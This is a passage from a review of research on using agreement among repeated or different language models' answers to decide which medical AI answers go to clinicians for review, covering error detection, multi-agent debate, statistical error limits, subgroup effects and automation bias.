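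Two other comparisons found that models gave fairly consistent answers where clinicians disagreed. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), the median standard deviation of ratings for one patient was 0.40 for models and 0.77 for physicians when the visit was long. Both rose when the visit was short, to 0.55 for models and 1.39 for physicians. *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* looked at a scale anaesthetists use to grade how ill a patient is before surgery. Models mostly gave the same grade when asked again about a case. They differed from the clinicians' most common grade mainly on cases where the clinicians were split, so many of those apparent errors may be defensible judgements.

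Some models do vary their answers on judgement calls. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, gave six models four hospital decisions on which practice is known to differ, with five runs each. On whether to transfuse a patient with heart failure whose haemoglobin had just dipped below the usual threshold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 each changed their recommendation in two of the five runs. But variation between runs is an unreliable guide to whether a question is contested, as another of the decisions shows. A man recovering from pneumonia wanted to go home, and a blood test suggested a slight decline in his kidney function. Three models favoured discharge and three favoured keeping him in, yet four of the six gave the same answer in all five runs and the other two each changed their answer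 only once. A doctor who put the question to just one of the models five times would have seen little or no sign of this disagreement.

Disagreement between different models may reflect clinical ambiguity better than disagreement between repeated runs of one model. *Large Language Models' Clinical Decision-Making on When to Perform a Kidney Biopsy* compared eight older models with nephrologists. On the question where the nephrologists agreed least, 31.6% of them chose their group's most common answer, as did only one model. On the question where they agreed most, 66.5% of them chose the most common answer, as did four models. The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from the two extremes of a short questionnaire.

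Physician disagreement is an imperfect measure of ambiguity. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed physicians' judgements of answers in a large set of health conversations. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the question was unclear. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases with genuine medical ambiguity, almost the same as the 13.2% in cases with no recognised uncertainty. Missing information also made diagnoses less consistent in the agent experiment by Zhang and colleagues. If models and physicians disagree for any shared reason, it may be missing information, which a service can often obtain by asking another question.

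A model's uncertainty can also concern the text it is reading and reveal little about the patient. Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, had a model read reports of heart scans and record how narrow each artery was. They measured its uncertainty from a single run, as the difference in probability between its two likeliest tokens at the least certain point of the answer. They then looked at two kinds of failure:

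- **Extraction failure:** the model recorded a different degree of narrowing from the one a radiologist took from the same report. This happened for 110 of 1,077 arteries, nearly always by one category.
- **Clinical discordance:** the scan report and a later, more reliable invasive test disagreed about whether the artery had a serious blockage.

Adding uncertainty to a prediction of extraction failure based on the artery, the narrowing and the amount of calcium raised the AUROC by 0.06, from 0.805. For clinical discordance, it added only 0.01, which was not statistically significant. Of the 138 arteries with both reference readings, 42 were clinically discordant. In 38 of those, the model had copied the report's finding correctly, but the later test contradicted it. Repeated runs would probably miss these contradictions too, since every run reads the same report.

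### Treatment advice and the tumour board

Cancer treatment decisions can be ambiguous, and the reference answers used to measure error may be wrong. Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, gave four models summaries of 107 cases from one Korean hospital's conference on liver, bile duct and pancreatic cancer. Four times per case, each model chose among surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy, surveillance and further tests. On average, Gemini 3 Pro's later answers differed from its first in 12.8% of cases, and GPT-4o's in 30.2%.

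The models' first answers matched the conference's decision in 48.6% to 72.9% of cases, depending on the model. Their most common answers matched in 66.3% to 74.5%, but that comparison excludes cases in which a model's answers tied, which are likely to be the hard ones. It therefore overstates the benefit of voting.

In 17 cases, all four models' recommendations differed from the conference's. This was much more likely when the specialists had recorded low confidence in their own decision, with an odds ratio of about 10. Only seven cases had that rating, so the interval is wide, from 1.5 to 69. It never happened among the 31 patients whose tumours could not be removed, who have fewer treatment options. Some of the models' "errors" on treatment were probably choices that another hospital's conference might have made. These results compare the models with the specialists, so they do not establish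 that one model's answers vary more between runs when the specialists are unsure.

Answers were even more consistent in *LLM-Assisted Interpretation of Kinematic Gait Data in Children with Cerebral Palsy*, a small pilot on surgery for these children. Average agreement across three runs exceeded 90%, and only one of 320 decisions was inconsistent enough to be left undecided. A referral rule based on disagreement would therefore have referred almost nothing.

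### As models repeat themselves more

Newer model versions may make this more common. Chandak and colleagues reran their dilemmas in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol. On 46 of the 50 cases, at least nine in ten of its answers matched, compared with 40 cases for GPT-5.2. Its majority recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's on six cases, so an update can change the advice while making it look more settled.

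The effect on referral is easiest to calculate for a rule that only distinguishes unanimous answers from all others:

AUROC = 0.5 + (share of right answers that are unanimous − share of wrong answers that are unanimous) / 2

On MedQA, Qwen3-8B was unanimous on roughly 65% of its right answers and 36% of its wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.65. If a later model were unanimous on 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones, the narrower gap would lower the AUROC to 0.55, even if the model made far fewer errors. Better models need not follow this pattern, because training could make right answers more consistent and leave wrong ones scattered, which would widen the gap.

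A test on patients' questions shows that disagreement may have little room left to predict error. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three models through their public websites. They asked each question twice, in separate conversations several days apart. The questions covered symptoms, medication and self-care, and a third described emergencies. Respiratory physicians who did not know which model had answered judged whether each reply was acceptable. To be acceptable, a reply had to be accurate and safe, mention the essential warning signs and recommend sufficiently urgent care.

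The physicians also compared the two replies to each question and called them consistent if they would lead the patient to do the same thing. ChatGPT-5.5's replies were consistent for 94.0% of questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash's for 89.3% and Grok 4.1's for 84.7%. Xiao and colleagues warn that a consistent pair can be unsafe twice, and their counts allow a minimum estimate of how often that problem would defeat a referral rule. Suppose a service showed patients the first reply and referred every question with an inconsistent pair:

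| Model | Unacceptable first replies | Inconsistent pairs | Most unacceptable replies the rule could catch | Fewest it would release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 18 | 9 | 9 (50%) | 9 of 141 (6%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28 | 16 | 16 (57%) | 12 of 134 (9%) |
| Grok 4.1 | 39 | 23 | 23 (59%) | 16 of 127 (13%) |

These are best cases because they assume that every inconsistent pair began with an unacceptable reply. The true result for ChatGPT-5.5 was probably worse. The reported agreement between its two rounds implies that about 15 questions got unacceptable replies both times, and at most nine of those could have been in inconsistent pairs.

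ChatGPT-5.5 was still the safest of the three because it made the fewest errors. It was also the most consistent, but consistency is a poor way to choose between models. *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics* tested models on reading electrocardiograms and found that the most accurate model gave the least consistent answers, while the most consistent one had the lowest accuracy.

Two replies are a weak test of disagreement, and more runs would probably have exposed some of the errors on which both replies agreed. Some of the inconsistency may also have come from changes that providers made to the models or settings on their public websites between the two rounds.

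## Whether unanimous errors can be caught

If all ten triage runs recommend home care, the agreement share is 1 and the entropy is 0, whether or not home care is right. Any score computed only from the votes has the same value for every unanimous case, so its AUROC among those cases is 0.5. Catching a unanimous error requires other information, such as the reasoning behind the answers, medical documents or a second model.

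Wang and colleagues built two checks, one on reasoning and one on documents. Their main test used Qwen3-8B's 746 unanimous MedQA answers, 100 of which were wrong.

### Whether the reasons support one another

The first check assumes that a model with the relevant knowledge will cite the same mechanism in every run. If the answer rests on a misconception, there is no true mechanism to cite, and each run may produce a different justification. The check has four steps:

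1. Extract the concluding claim from each of the eight explanations. A fixed rule searches the last five sentences and keeps up to three that contain a cue such as "therefore" or "most likely". If there are none, it keeps the final sentence.
2. For each pair of claims, use an entailment model to estimate the probability that claim i implies claim j (eᵢⱼ) and the probability that j implies i (eⱼᵢ).
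3. Keep the lower of the two probabilities.
4. Average the results over all 28 pairs.

support = average of min(eᵢⱼ, eⱼᵢ) over all pairs i < j

If one claim implies another with probability 0.9 but the second implies the first with probability only 0.2, the pair contributes 0.2 to the score. Wang and colleagues call this score "rationale semantic entropy", but a high value means the reasons agree.

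Among unanimous answers, the score had an AUROC of 0.587 on MedQA and 0.613 on the medical part of MMLU-Pro. Both are better than any vote can do, but still weak. One likely reason is that a concluding claim often just restates the chosen option. In the paper's example, the extracted claim is that option C most accurately describes what an antibody does. Eight claims like that would support one another regardless of the reasoning that came before them.

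Comparing the reasons behind a unanimous answer can also mislead. In the hospital pneumonia case described earlier, all eight explanations wrongly assumed that the infection was caught at home, so the reasons agreed even though the answer was wrong. Reasons can also differ when the answer is right. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives the example of three agents that all correctly choose atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. One explains that the drug stimulates beta-1 receptors, another that it blocks muscarinic receptors, and the third that it inhibits an enzyme. Only the explanation about muscarinic receptors is right, so a check on reasons would cast doubt on a correct answer.

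### Searching for evidence against the answer

The second check challenges the answer with documents:

1. Tell the model that every run chose this answer, and ask it to write two to four search queries for evidence that could contradict it.
2. Retrieve up to eight passages from a medical library.
3. Ask the question eight more times with those passages in the prompt. The instruction is to re-examine the answer but not to change it "unless the evidence genuinely warrants it".
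4. Calculate the keep rate, which is the fraction of the eight new runs that retain the original answer.

In the pneumonia case, one query was about common causes of hospital-acquired pneumonia in stroke patients. With the retrieved passages in the prompt, all eight runs switched to the correct answer, so the keep rate was 0. On a question about the antibody IgA, all eight runs kept the unanimous answer, which was correct.

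Wang and colleagues say that an answer has flipped when it no longer wins the majority of the new runs. Across three exam sets, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers flipped, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. Control tests on MedQA separated the effect of the passages from that of the challenge itself:

| Instruction | Passages | Wrong answers that flipped | Right answers that flipped |
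|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge the answer | Evidence against it | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Challenge the answer | None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Challenge the answer | On unrelated questions | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Neutral | Evidence against it | 12.0% | 3.6% |

The content of the passages caused the flips. Asking the model to reconsider without giving it anything new to read changed none of the 746 answers.

Most unanimous errors still went undetected. On MedQA, 14 of the 100 wrong answers flipped, along with about 27 of the 646 right ones. If a service referred these 41 questions to a clinician, about a third of the referrals would involve an error. Among the remaining unanimous answers, the error rate would be 12.2%, down only slightly from 13.4%. Replacing the original answers with the new ones would lower accuracy, because it would lose about 27 right answers and correct at most 14 wrong ones.

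The keep rate is more informative than a simple flip because it also reflects cases where only a few runs change. Its AUROC among unanimous answers was 0.642 on MedQA, 0.638 on MMLU-Pro and 0.729 on MedMCQA. Adding the check on reasons raised the MedQA AUROC to 0.685, and adding token probability as well raised it to 0.730.

Token probability alone scored 0.680, almost as high as the two new checks together, and a service can record it during the original runs. But over all MedQA questions, including those with split votes, it scored 0.400, which is worse than guessing. A service would have to confirm that token probability works on its own past unanimous answers before relying on it for new ones.

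The search for counter-evidence took a median of 114 seconds and 4,381 output tokens per question, on top of about 72 seconds for the original answer. That delay would be acceptable for a specialist opinion but awkward in a live triage conversation. Only unanimous answers need the check, but most MedQA questions got unanimous answers.

The thresholds would also need resetting for each model, because Llama-3.1-8B changed its answers much more often than Qwen3-8B, flipping up to 54.2% of wrong answers and up to 28.3% of right ones. All three models tested had about 8 billion parameters, and every question was multiple-choice. Larger models might make better use of the passages, or might already have learned what they contain in training.

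### What the checks add when every question counts

Wang and colleagues also built a process score for all questions, whether or not the answers were unanimous. It combines 34 measurements from the system's log, including how quickly the runs converged, whether a minority answer persisted, whether the reasons agreed and whether later searches kept finding the same documents. The score does not use the counter-evidence test.

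On MedQA, the process score had an AUROC of 0.696, compared with 0.681 for the answer entropy of the first eight runs. The AUROCs were 0.704 and 0.703 on MMLU-Pro, and 0.659 and 0.641 on MedMCQA. When the researchers removed the measurements of reasoning, the process score's AUROC on MedQA fell to 0.682. The small advantage therefore came from those measurements, and the detailed vote history added almost nothing to the first-round entropy. Wang and colleagues also use such scores to set a statistical limit on the error rate among released answers.

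### Two-phase verification

A model can also test an answer by questioning its own explanation. Wu, Yu and Zhou (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering*, proposed a method called two-phase verification, which needs neither documents nor token probabilities:

1. The model answers the question and explains its answer step by step.
2. It writes a check question about the factual claim in each step.
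3. It answers each check question without seeing the explanation.
4. It answers each check question again, this time with the original claim in the prompt.
5. An entailment model decides whether the two answers mean the same.

uncertainty = number of claims with inconsistent answers / total number of claims

In one example, the explanation claims that ringed sideroblasts, a type of abnormal red-cell precursor, are characteristic of iron overload. The check question asks which condition these cells typically indicate. If the model answers "sideroblastic anaemia" on its own but "iron overload" after reading the claim, the answers conflict and the claim counts towards uncertainty. If the model has learned the wrong association so firmly that it answers "iron overload" both times, the check misses the error. The method can therefore catch a slip in an explanation but not a firmly learned misconception,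 which is the more likely cause of a unanimous error.

The first results were modest. Across two Llama 2 models and three sets of biomedical questions, two-phase verification had an average AUROC of 0.586 and semantic entropy had an average of 0.533. Both models are now very old, and the smaller one answered only about 30% of MedQA questions correctly.

A newer test comes from Martinez (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*. Four copies of Qwen2.5-7B played specialists in lung, heart, brain and digestive disease. Each one answered, stated its confidence and checked four claims from its explanation. Martinez then reduced the confidence in proportion to the inconsistencies:

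specialist score = stated confidence × (1 − share of inconsistent claims)

A specialist with a confidence of 0.9 and one inconsistent claim out of four would score 0.675. The system adds up the scores behind each option and chooses the option with the highest total. On 250 MedQA questions, the results were:

| System | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 54.4% | 0.355 | 0.574 |
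| One specialist with verification | 54.4% | 0.178 | 0.556 |
| Four specialists | 57.2% | 0.336 | 0.587 |
| Four specialists with verification | 59.2% | 0.091 | 0.630 |

Verification brought confidence much closer to actual accuracy but did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The unverified specialist reported about 90% confidence and was right 54% of the time, so almost any reduction in confidence would have improved calibration. The full system's AUROC was 0.056 higher than one specialist's, a difference that could be due to chance with 250 questions.

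On MedMCQA, which depends more on recalling facts, adding verification to the four specialists lowered accuracy from 46.8% to 44.0%. Martinez explains that a specialist can reason consistently from a false premise, receive a high score and override a correct majority. The full system also needed about 16 times as many model calls as one specialist.

This test provides little evidence about unanimous errors because Martinez mainly selected questions on which the specialists disagreed. It is still unclear whether the method is useful when every answer is the same.

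### Votes across different models

Comparing a model's answers with those of a different model may catch errors that the first model makes consistently, but how well this works depends on how often the two make the same mistake. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, only 0.4% of their matching answers would be wrong. Now suppose that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that they then choose the same wrong option 60% of the time. They would give matching right answers on 85% of questions and matching wrong answers on 3%, so 3.4% of their matching answers would be wrong. That is about a third of each model's own error rate, but more than eight times the rate if their errors were independent.

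The 60% in this example comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models on 14,042 general exam questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On a harder set answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. A hospital that pairs the two best available models may therefore get less independent answers than it expects, even if the models come from different companies.

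Some of these shared errors come from mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same option, and the paper attributes such agreement to flawed questions.

In the most relevant medical test, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put 200 written radiology questions to four groups of three models (*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*). They counted how often all three models in a group chose the same wrong option, first without documents and then with text retrieved from the reference site Radiopaedia. The last group's counts in the table are derived from the reported averages.

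| Models in the group | Accuracy of the vote | Same wrong option from all three | Share of the vote's errors that were unanimous | Same wrong option, with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Small 3.2 | 86.5% | 4.5% | 33% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek-R1 | 85.5% | 7.0% | 48% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3 with 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters | 80.0% | 7.5% | 38% | 5.5% |
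| Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 | 80.0% | 4.5% | 23% | 6.0% |

Mixing developers did not remove unanimous errors. The group of large models from three developers had almost as many as the all-Qwen group, and a difference of 0.5 points is one question. The last group had fewer unanimous errors for its accuracy, probably because its much weaker Llama model made different mistakes. On average, voting was also slightly less accurate than each group's best model.

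Retrieved text did not help overall, perhaps because all three models received the same passages. A misleading passage can push them all towards the same wrong option. But when the researchers supplied a clinician's explanation supporting the right answer, plus one distracting sentence, unanimous errors fell to between 1.5% and 2.0% in the first three groups. The clinicians knew the answers when they wrote the explanations, so this result is an upper limit on what good evidence could achieve. Still, it suggests that many shared errors come from missing knowledge that the right document could supply.

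Legal tests give mixed evidence on whether voting across different models helps. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But in *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026), a vote across model families scored 91.9%, compared with 87.2% for a single model given three different prompts. Pairs of models from different families disagreed on 17.5% of questions, compared with 11.4% for pairs from the same family. The mixed vote had more members, some of them possibly stronger, so diversity may not explain the whole gain.

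These results are compatible. Adding a different model can reveal more errors than repeating the same one, but a vote that includes weaker models can still be less accurate than the best model alone. For referral, a second model is useful mainly because it may disagree with the first. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) similarly chooses each new model in a group for the information it adds. It tests this method on MedMCQA because models' errors often overlap more on medical questions.

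Agreement between two models can be very useful when the answer is in the text they are given. In *Collaborative Large Language Models for Automated Data Extraction in Living Systematic Reviews* (Khan, Ayub and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus each extracted 23 items from each of 17 papers on prostate cancer trials. Their answers matched for 342 of 391 items (87%), and 94% of the matching answers were accurate. When the answers differed, GPT-4-turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%.

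Having a person review only the 49 mismatches would have found errors efficiently, but it would have missed about 20 cases where the models gave the same wrong answer, or roughly 40% to 45% of each model's errors. These figures probably overstate how well the method would work for clinical advice, because a diagnosis is harder to verify than a number copied from a paper.

### Agreement reached by discussion

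Khan and colleagues then showed each model the other's answer to the 49 disputed items. After this exchange, the models agreed on 25 of them, and 76% of those answers were accurate, compared with 94% of the answers that had matched independently. The disputed items were harder, which explains at least part of the difference.

In many medical systems, several agents read one another's answers before a final vote. An agent that has read another's answer may repeat it, so its agreement can add less evidence than a second independent answer would.

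Discussion does not reliably move agents towards the right answer. *Debate or Vote* (2025) describes debate as a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value:

E(pₜ | earlier rounds) = pₜ₋₁

Here pₜ is the chance that an agent is right after round t. Individual agents may change their answers, but on average as many switch away from the right answer as switch to it. In the paper's test on professional medicine questions, Qwen2.5-7B agents scored 80.2% in both the first and fifth rounds. On formal logic, debate lowered accuracy from 49.4% to 40.5%.

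Wang and Yang compared independent votes with one round of debate among three copies of Qwen2.5-72B. Debate changed accuracy by 0.4 points on MedQA and not at all on MedThink-Bench, a set of harder medical questions. Among agents that agreed on an answer, debate reduced contradictions without producing a shared explanation. The share of reasoning steps that contradicted one another fell from 14.4% to 5.4% on MedThink-Bench, but the similarity of the agents' reasoning also fell, from 0.801 to 0.769, and they covered fewer of the points that experts considered necessary.

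The fall in contradictions is less certain than the fall in similarity. After debate, 14.2% of the MedThink-Bench questions had no majority answer, up from 5.6%, and were left out of the measurement. When Wang and Yang assumed the worst case for the missing questions, contradictions no longer fell, but the reasoning still aligned less well than under independent voting.

A stricter form of debate required each agent to state a claim, name the medical fact behind it and say whether it agreed with a specific claim from another agent. Similarity rose to 0.914 on MedThink-Bench, but accuracy fell by 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Better-aligned reasoning may make a discussion easier for a clinician to inspect, but it is not evidence that the answer is right.

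In the largest audit of medical multi-agent systems, *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for where discussion goes wrong. They ran six designs on 14,400 cases and had a language model check each stage. In 98.4% of cases, at least one agent repeated earlier views instead of re-examining the evidence. In 28.8%, the system gave an opinion extra weight because of the agent's assigned role, such as "radiologist".

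A correct minority view lost to a wrong majority in 5.1% of cases. The rate was about 4% when the system first combined the agents' views and 17% to 19% in the second and third rounds. In one question about a brain scan, one agent correctly identified enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, but two others described them as normal, and the final summary adopted the majority view.

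These figures do not prove that discussion suppresses correct views more often than voting does, because an ordinary majority vote would also have rejected the minority answer on the brain scan. The later rounds probably contain harder cases too, since easy ones tend to end early. Across all ten types of failure, medical experts also rejected 48 of the 200 failures the automated checker had flagged and found 6 failures among the 200 cases it had passed.

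A pathology case from the audit is clearer evidence that discussion can do harm. An agent first chose the right option but misread a label in the image as a surgical clamp. The other agents built on that description, and the group ended up unanimous on a wrong answer. A system that reported only the final vote would have hidden that an agent had initially chosen the correct answer.

In later rounds, Wang and colleagues' medical system gives the model earlier answers and instructs it to respond "towards lower entropy", which encourages agreement whether or not the leading answer is right. The error rate was 13.4% when the runs agreed immediately and 58.2% when they agreed in the fourth round. The extra rounds did not necessarily cause those errors, since harder questions take longer to settle, but the final vote does not distinguish early agreement from late. On MedQA, agreement in the first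 round had an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.512 for agreement at the end. A service that lets agents confer should therefore save their first, independent answers and use those to decide which cases a clinician checks.

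## Whether a referral rule holds for new patients and helps clinicians

A hospital sets a referral threshold on past cases, where it knows which answers were right, and then applies it to new patients. The error rate can be higher for the new patients. In one test, Wang and colleagues set a threshold on half of their MedQA questions so that 10% of the released answers would be wrong. On the other half, 15.7% of the released answers were wrong.

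Luck is one reason for such a gap. Among the ten triage patients in the first section, a threshold of 0.8 looked best because only one of the six released answers was wrong. Another ten patients could easily have favoured a different threshold. A hospital that picks the threshold that did best on its past cases will usually overestimate how well it will work on new ones.

### Putting a limit on the error rate

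A method called Learn-then-Test allows for luck. It gives a limit on selective risk, the error rate among released answers, that holds with a stated level of confidence:

1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate, α, and the acceptable chance of certifying a threshold that exceeds it, usually 5%.
2. List the candidate thresholds.
3. For each threshold, count how many past answers it would have released (n) and how many of those were wrong (E).
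4. Calculate the chance of seeing E or fewer errors if the true error rate were α.
5. Accept the threshold only if that chance is small enough. If several pass, use the one that releases the most answers.

The calculation in step 4 is:

p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ E)

When none of the released answers was wrong, this simplifies to (1 − α)ⁿ. For a single threshold fixed in advance and 95% confidence, the result must be 0.05 or less. With α = 10%, 0.9²⁸ is 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ is 0.047, so the service needs 29 error-free answers. With α = 1%, it needs 299. Each error raises the requirement:

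| Errors among released answers | Answers needed for a 10% limit | For a 5% limit | For a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

These numbers cover only released answers. A service that refers half its cases needs about 600 past cases with known outcomes to get 299 released answers.

Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so each test has to be stricter. Wang and colleagues tried 20 thresholds in each of two groups of questions, so they divided the 5% significance level by 40. At that stricter level, showing that the error rate is below 10% takes 64 error-free answers instead of 29, and showing that it is below 1% takes 666 instead of 299.

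The same arithmetic applies to the simulated triage by Zhang and colleagues, which released 272 diagnoses with three errors. If they had fixed the 0.90 threshold in advance, the result would support an error limit of 3% but not 2%. If 0.90 had been one of 40 thresholds tested, the result would support only a 5% limit.

### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction offers a different guarantee. Ke, Lin and colleagues (2025) used it in *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* to return a set of options instead of a single answer. They sampled answers repeatedly and kept every option that appeared often enough. In the triage example, a minimum share of 15% would keep the emergency department (seven runs) and the clinic (two) and drop home care (one).

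Past cases determine the minimum share. With n past cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the sets may leave out the right answer in at most this fraction of them:

(α(n + 1) − 1) / n

With 99 past cases and a 10% miss rate, the answer sets may leave out the right answer in 9 of those cases. The sets will then contain the right answer for at least 90% of new patients on average, provided that new and past cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Ke and colleagues report that, with four small models, their sets met the requested limits on three medical exams.

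A service could release an answer when the set contains one option and refer the patient when it contains more. However, the guarantee applies to all patients together, including those the service refers. Suppose the sets miss the right answer for 100 of 1,000 patients, and 400 patients get a single option. If 80 of the misses fall among those 400, one in five released answers is wrong even though the 90% guarantee holds. A hospital that wants to limit errors among released answers needs to test the error rate for those answers directly, as Learn-then-Test does.

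Unanimous errors are also a problem for these sets. On 100 MedQA questions, about 8% of the test, Qwen3-8B gave the same wrong answer in all eight runs. To bring the miss rate down to 5%, the sets would have to include options that no run chose. Those options all have zero votes, so a rule based on votes would have to include all of them, and every set would contain every option.

### Certified limits on exam questions

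Wang and colleagues applied Learn-then-Test separately to questions on which the first eight runs agreed and questions on which the runs agreed only in later rounds. They withheld the answer if the runs never agreed. For unanimous answers, they used the scores from their checks on reasons and counter-evidence.

Under a 15% limit, the rule released 55% of Qwen3-8B's unanimous MedQA answers, or about 32% of all questions, and 9.0% of the released answers were wrong. These are averages over 50 random splits of the questions into calibration and test halves, and no split exceeded the limit.

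Only 13.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong, so releasing all of them would have met the 15% limit. The rule withheld so many because about 370 calibration questions were too few to prove that the error rate was below the limit. When Wang and colleagues calibrated on 875 unanimous questions instead, the rule could release 89% of the answers under the same limit.

The scores improved the choice of which answers to refer. Among 1,000 unanimous answers with 134 errors, the original rule would release 553 answers with about 50 errors and refer 447 with about 84. Referring 447 answers at random would catch about 60 errors.

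Far fewer answers could be released under stricter limits. With the extra calibration questions, a 10% limit allowed the release of 22% of the unanimous answers, and 6.5% of those released were wrong. For HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which had fewer unanimous errors, the same limit allowed the release of 41% without extra data.

A 15% limit would permit about one wrong answer in seven, which is too many for most clinical decisions that nobody reviews. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with an AI from the company Legion on more than 98% of its first 250 prescription requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Agreement with a physician is not the same as being right, but even the first of these requirements is much stricter than a 15% limit because it allows disagreement on less than 2% of requests.

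Under a single limit, every error also counts the same, although sending a patient with chest pain home is much worse than sending a patient with a cold to a clinic. A service could set a separate limit for dangerous errors, but showing that they occur in fewer than one in 1,000 released cases would take 2,995 released cases with no dangerous errors.

### When new patients or settings differ

Both guarantees depend on new cases resembling the old ones. Wang and colleagues assume that cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. A hospital can break this assumption by opening a children's ward, changing its record template or updating the model.

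When Wang and colleagues pooled calibration questions from two medical exams, MedQA and MMLU-Pro, they found no usable threshold at any limit they tried. They attribute this to the exams' different rates of unanimous error. A hospital that borrows another's cases to reach 299 may therefore gain less than it hopes.

A limit can also hold on average and fail for one kind of patient. Under the 15% limit on MedQA, the error rate among released answers was 4.0% in endocrinology and 19.1% in emergency medicine. The emergency medicine figure is rough because it rests on only about 24 released answers, but that specialty is the closest to triage.

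Suppose 19% of released emergency answers and 8% of other released answers are wrong. The overall error rate is 9.1% if emergencies make up 10% of released answers, but 15.7% if they make up 70%. At the higher rate, the service exceeds its error limit even though neither the model nor the threshold has changed.

Zhang and colleagues' consistency score also depends on the embedding model. At a threshold of 0.85, the rule released 62.6% of cases with MiniLM, 63.7% with MPNet and 73.9% with BGE. BGE did not make the released diagnoses more accurate. Switching from MiniLM to BGE would have released about 62 more of the 551 cases, although the diagnoses were the same.

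The results also varied with the number of runs and the temperature, and different language models needed different thresholds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a hospital must calibrate the threshold to its own configuration, which means recalibrating after each significant change.

Zhang and colleagues also found that diagnoses were less accurate for older patients than for younger adults in both sets of hospital records. Differences between men and women were smaller. Exploratory results at a fixed threshold raised the same concern about age. The researchers could not tell whether the age gap was due to harder cases, differences in documentation or bias in the model.

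The effect on older patients depends on whether the model's answers disagree when it makes errors on their cases. If they do, the rule refers more older patients, who wait longer but get a clinician's attention. If the model repeats the same wrong answer, older patients receive more wrong answers without review. A limit on the overall error rate can hide this. If half of the released cases are older patients with a 3% error rate and half are younger patients with a 1% rate, the service meets a 2% limit while older patients are three times as likely as younger ones to receive a wrong answer.

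Separate thresholds for each age group would help, but each group then needs its own evidence. Supporting a 1% error limit in each of three groups requires at least 897 released cases in total, all without error. Hospitals will have the most trouble collecting enough cases for the groups they see least often.

### False alarms and clinicians' time

A referral is a false alarm if the model's answer was right. In the simulated triage, the rule referred 94% of wrong diagnoses and 46% of right ones, and 82% of referrals were false alarms. The share of false alarms depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. The table applies the same two referral rates to 1,000 cases, using five minutes per review purely as an illustration.

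| Model's error rate | Cases referred | Errors caught | False alarms among referrals | Total review time | Review time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 605 | 283 | 53% | 50 hours | 11 minutes |
| 9.4% | 506 | 89 | 82% | 42 hours | 29 minutes |
| 2% | 471 | 19 | 96% | 39 hours | 2 hours |
| 0.5% | 463 | 5 | 99% | 39 hours | 8 hours |

When the model's error rate falls from 30% to 0.5%, clinicians' review time falls by less than a quarter, but they catch 98% fewer errors. At the lower error rate, they spend almost all of that time reviewing correct answers on which the runs disagreed. A hospital that moves to a more accurate model but keeps its old threshold could pay a doctor for a full day of review to find one error.

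Careful review also becomes harder to sustain when errors are rare. A clinician who finds errors in half of all referrals has good reason to look closely, but will probably start approving referrals by habit if only one in a hundred contains an error.

The table is pessimistic in one respect, because a better model's repeated answers may agree more often on the cases it gets right. The hospital can also lower the threshold as the model improves. Either way, the hospital has to keep measuring the error rate, which requires reviewing some released cases too.

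### What clinicians do with AI advice

Referral prevents harm only if clinicians correct the wrong answers they receive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues published in NEJM AI in 2026, gives reason to doubt that they will. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

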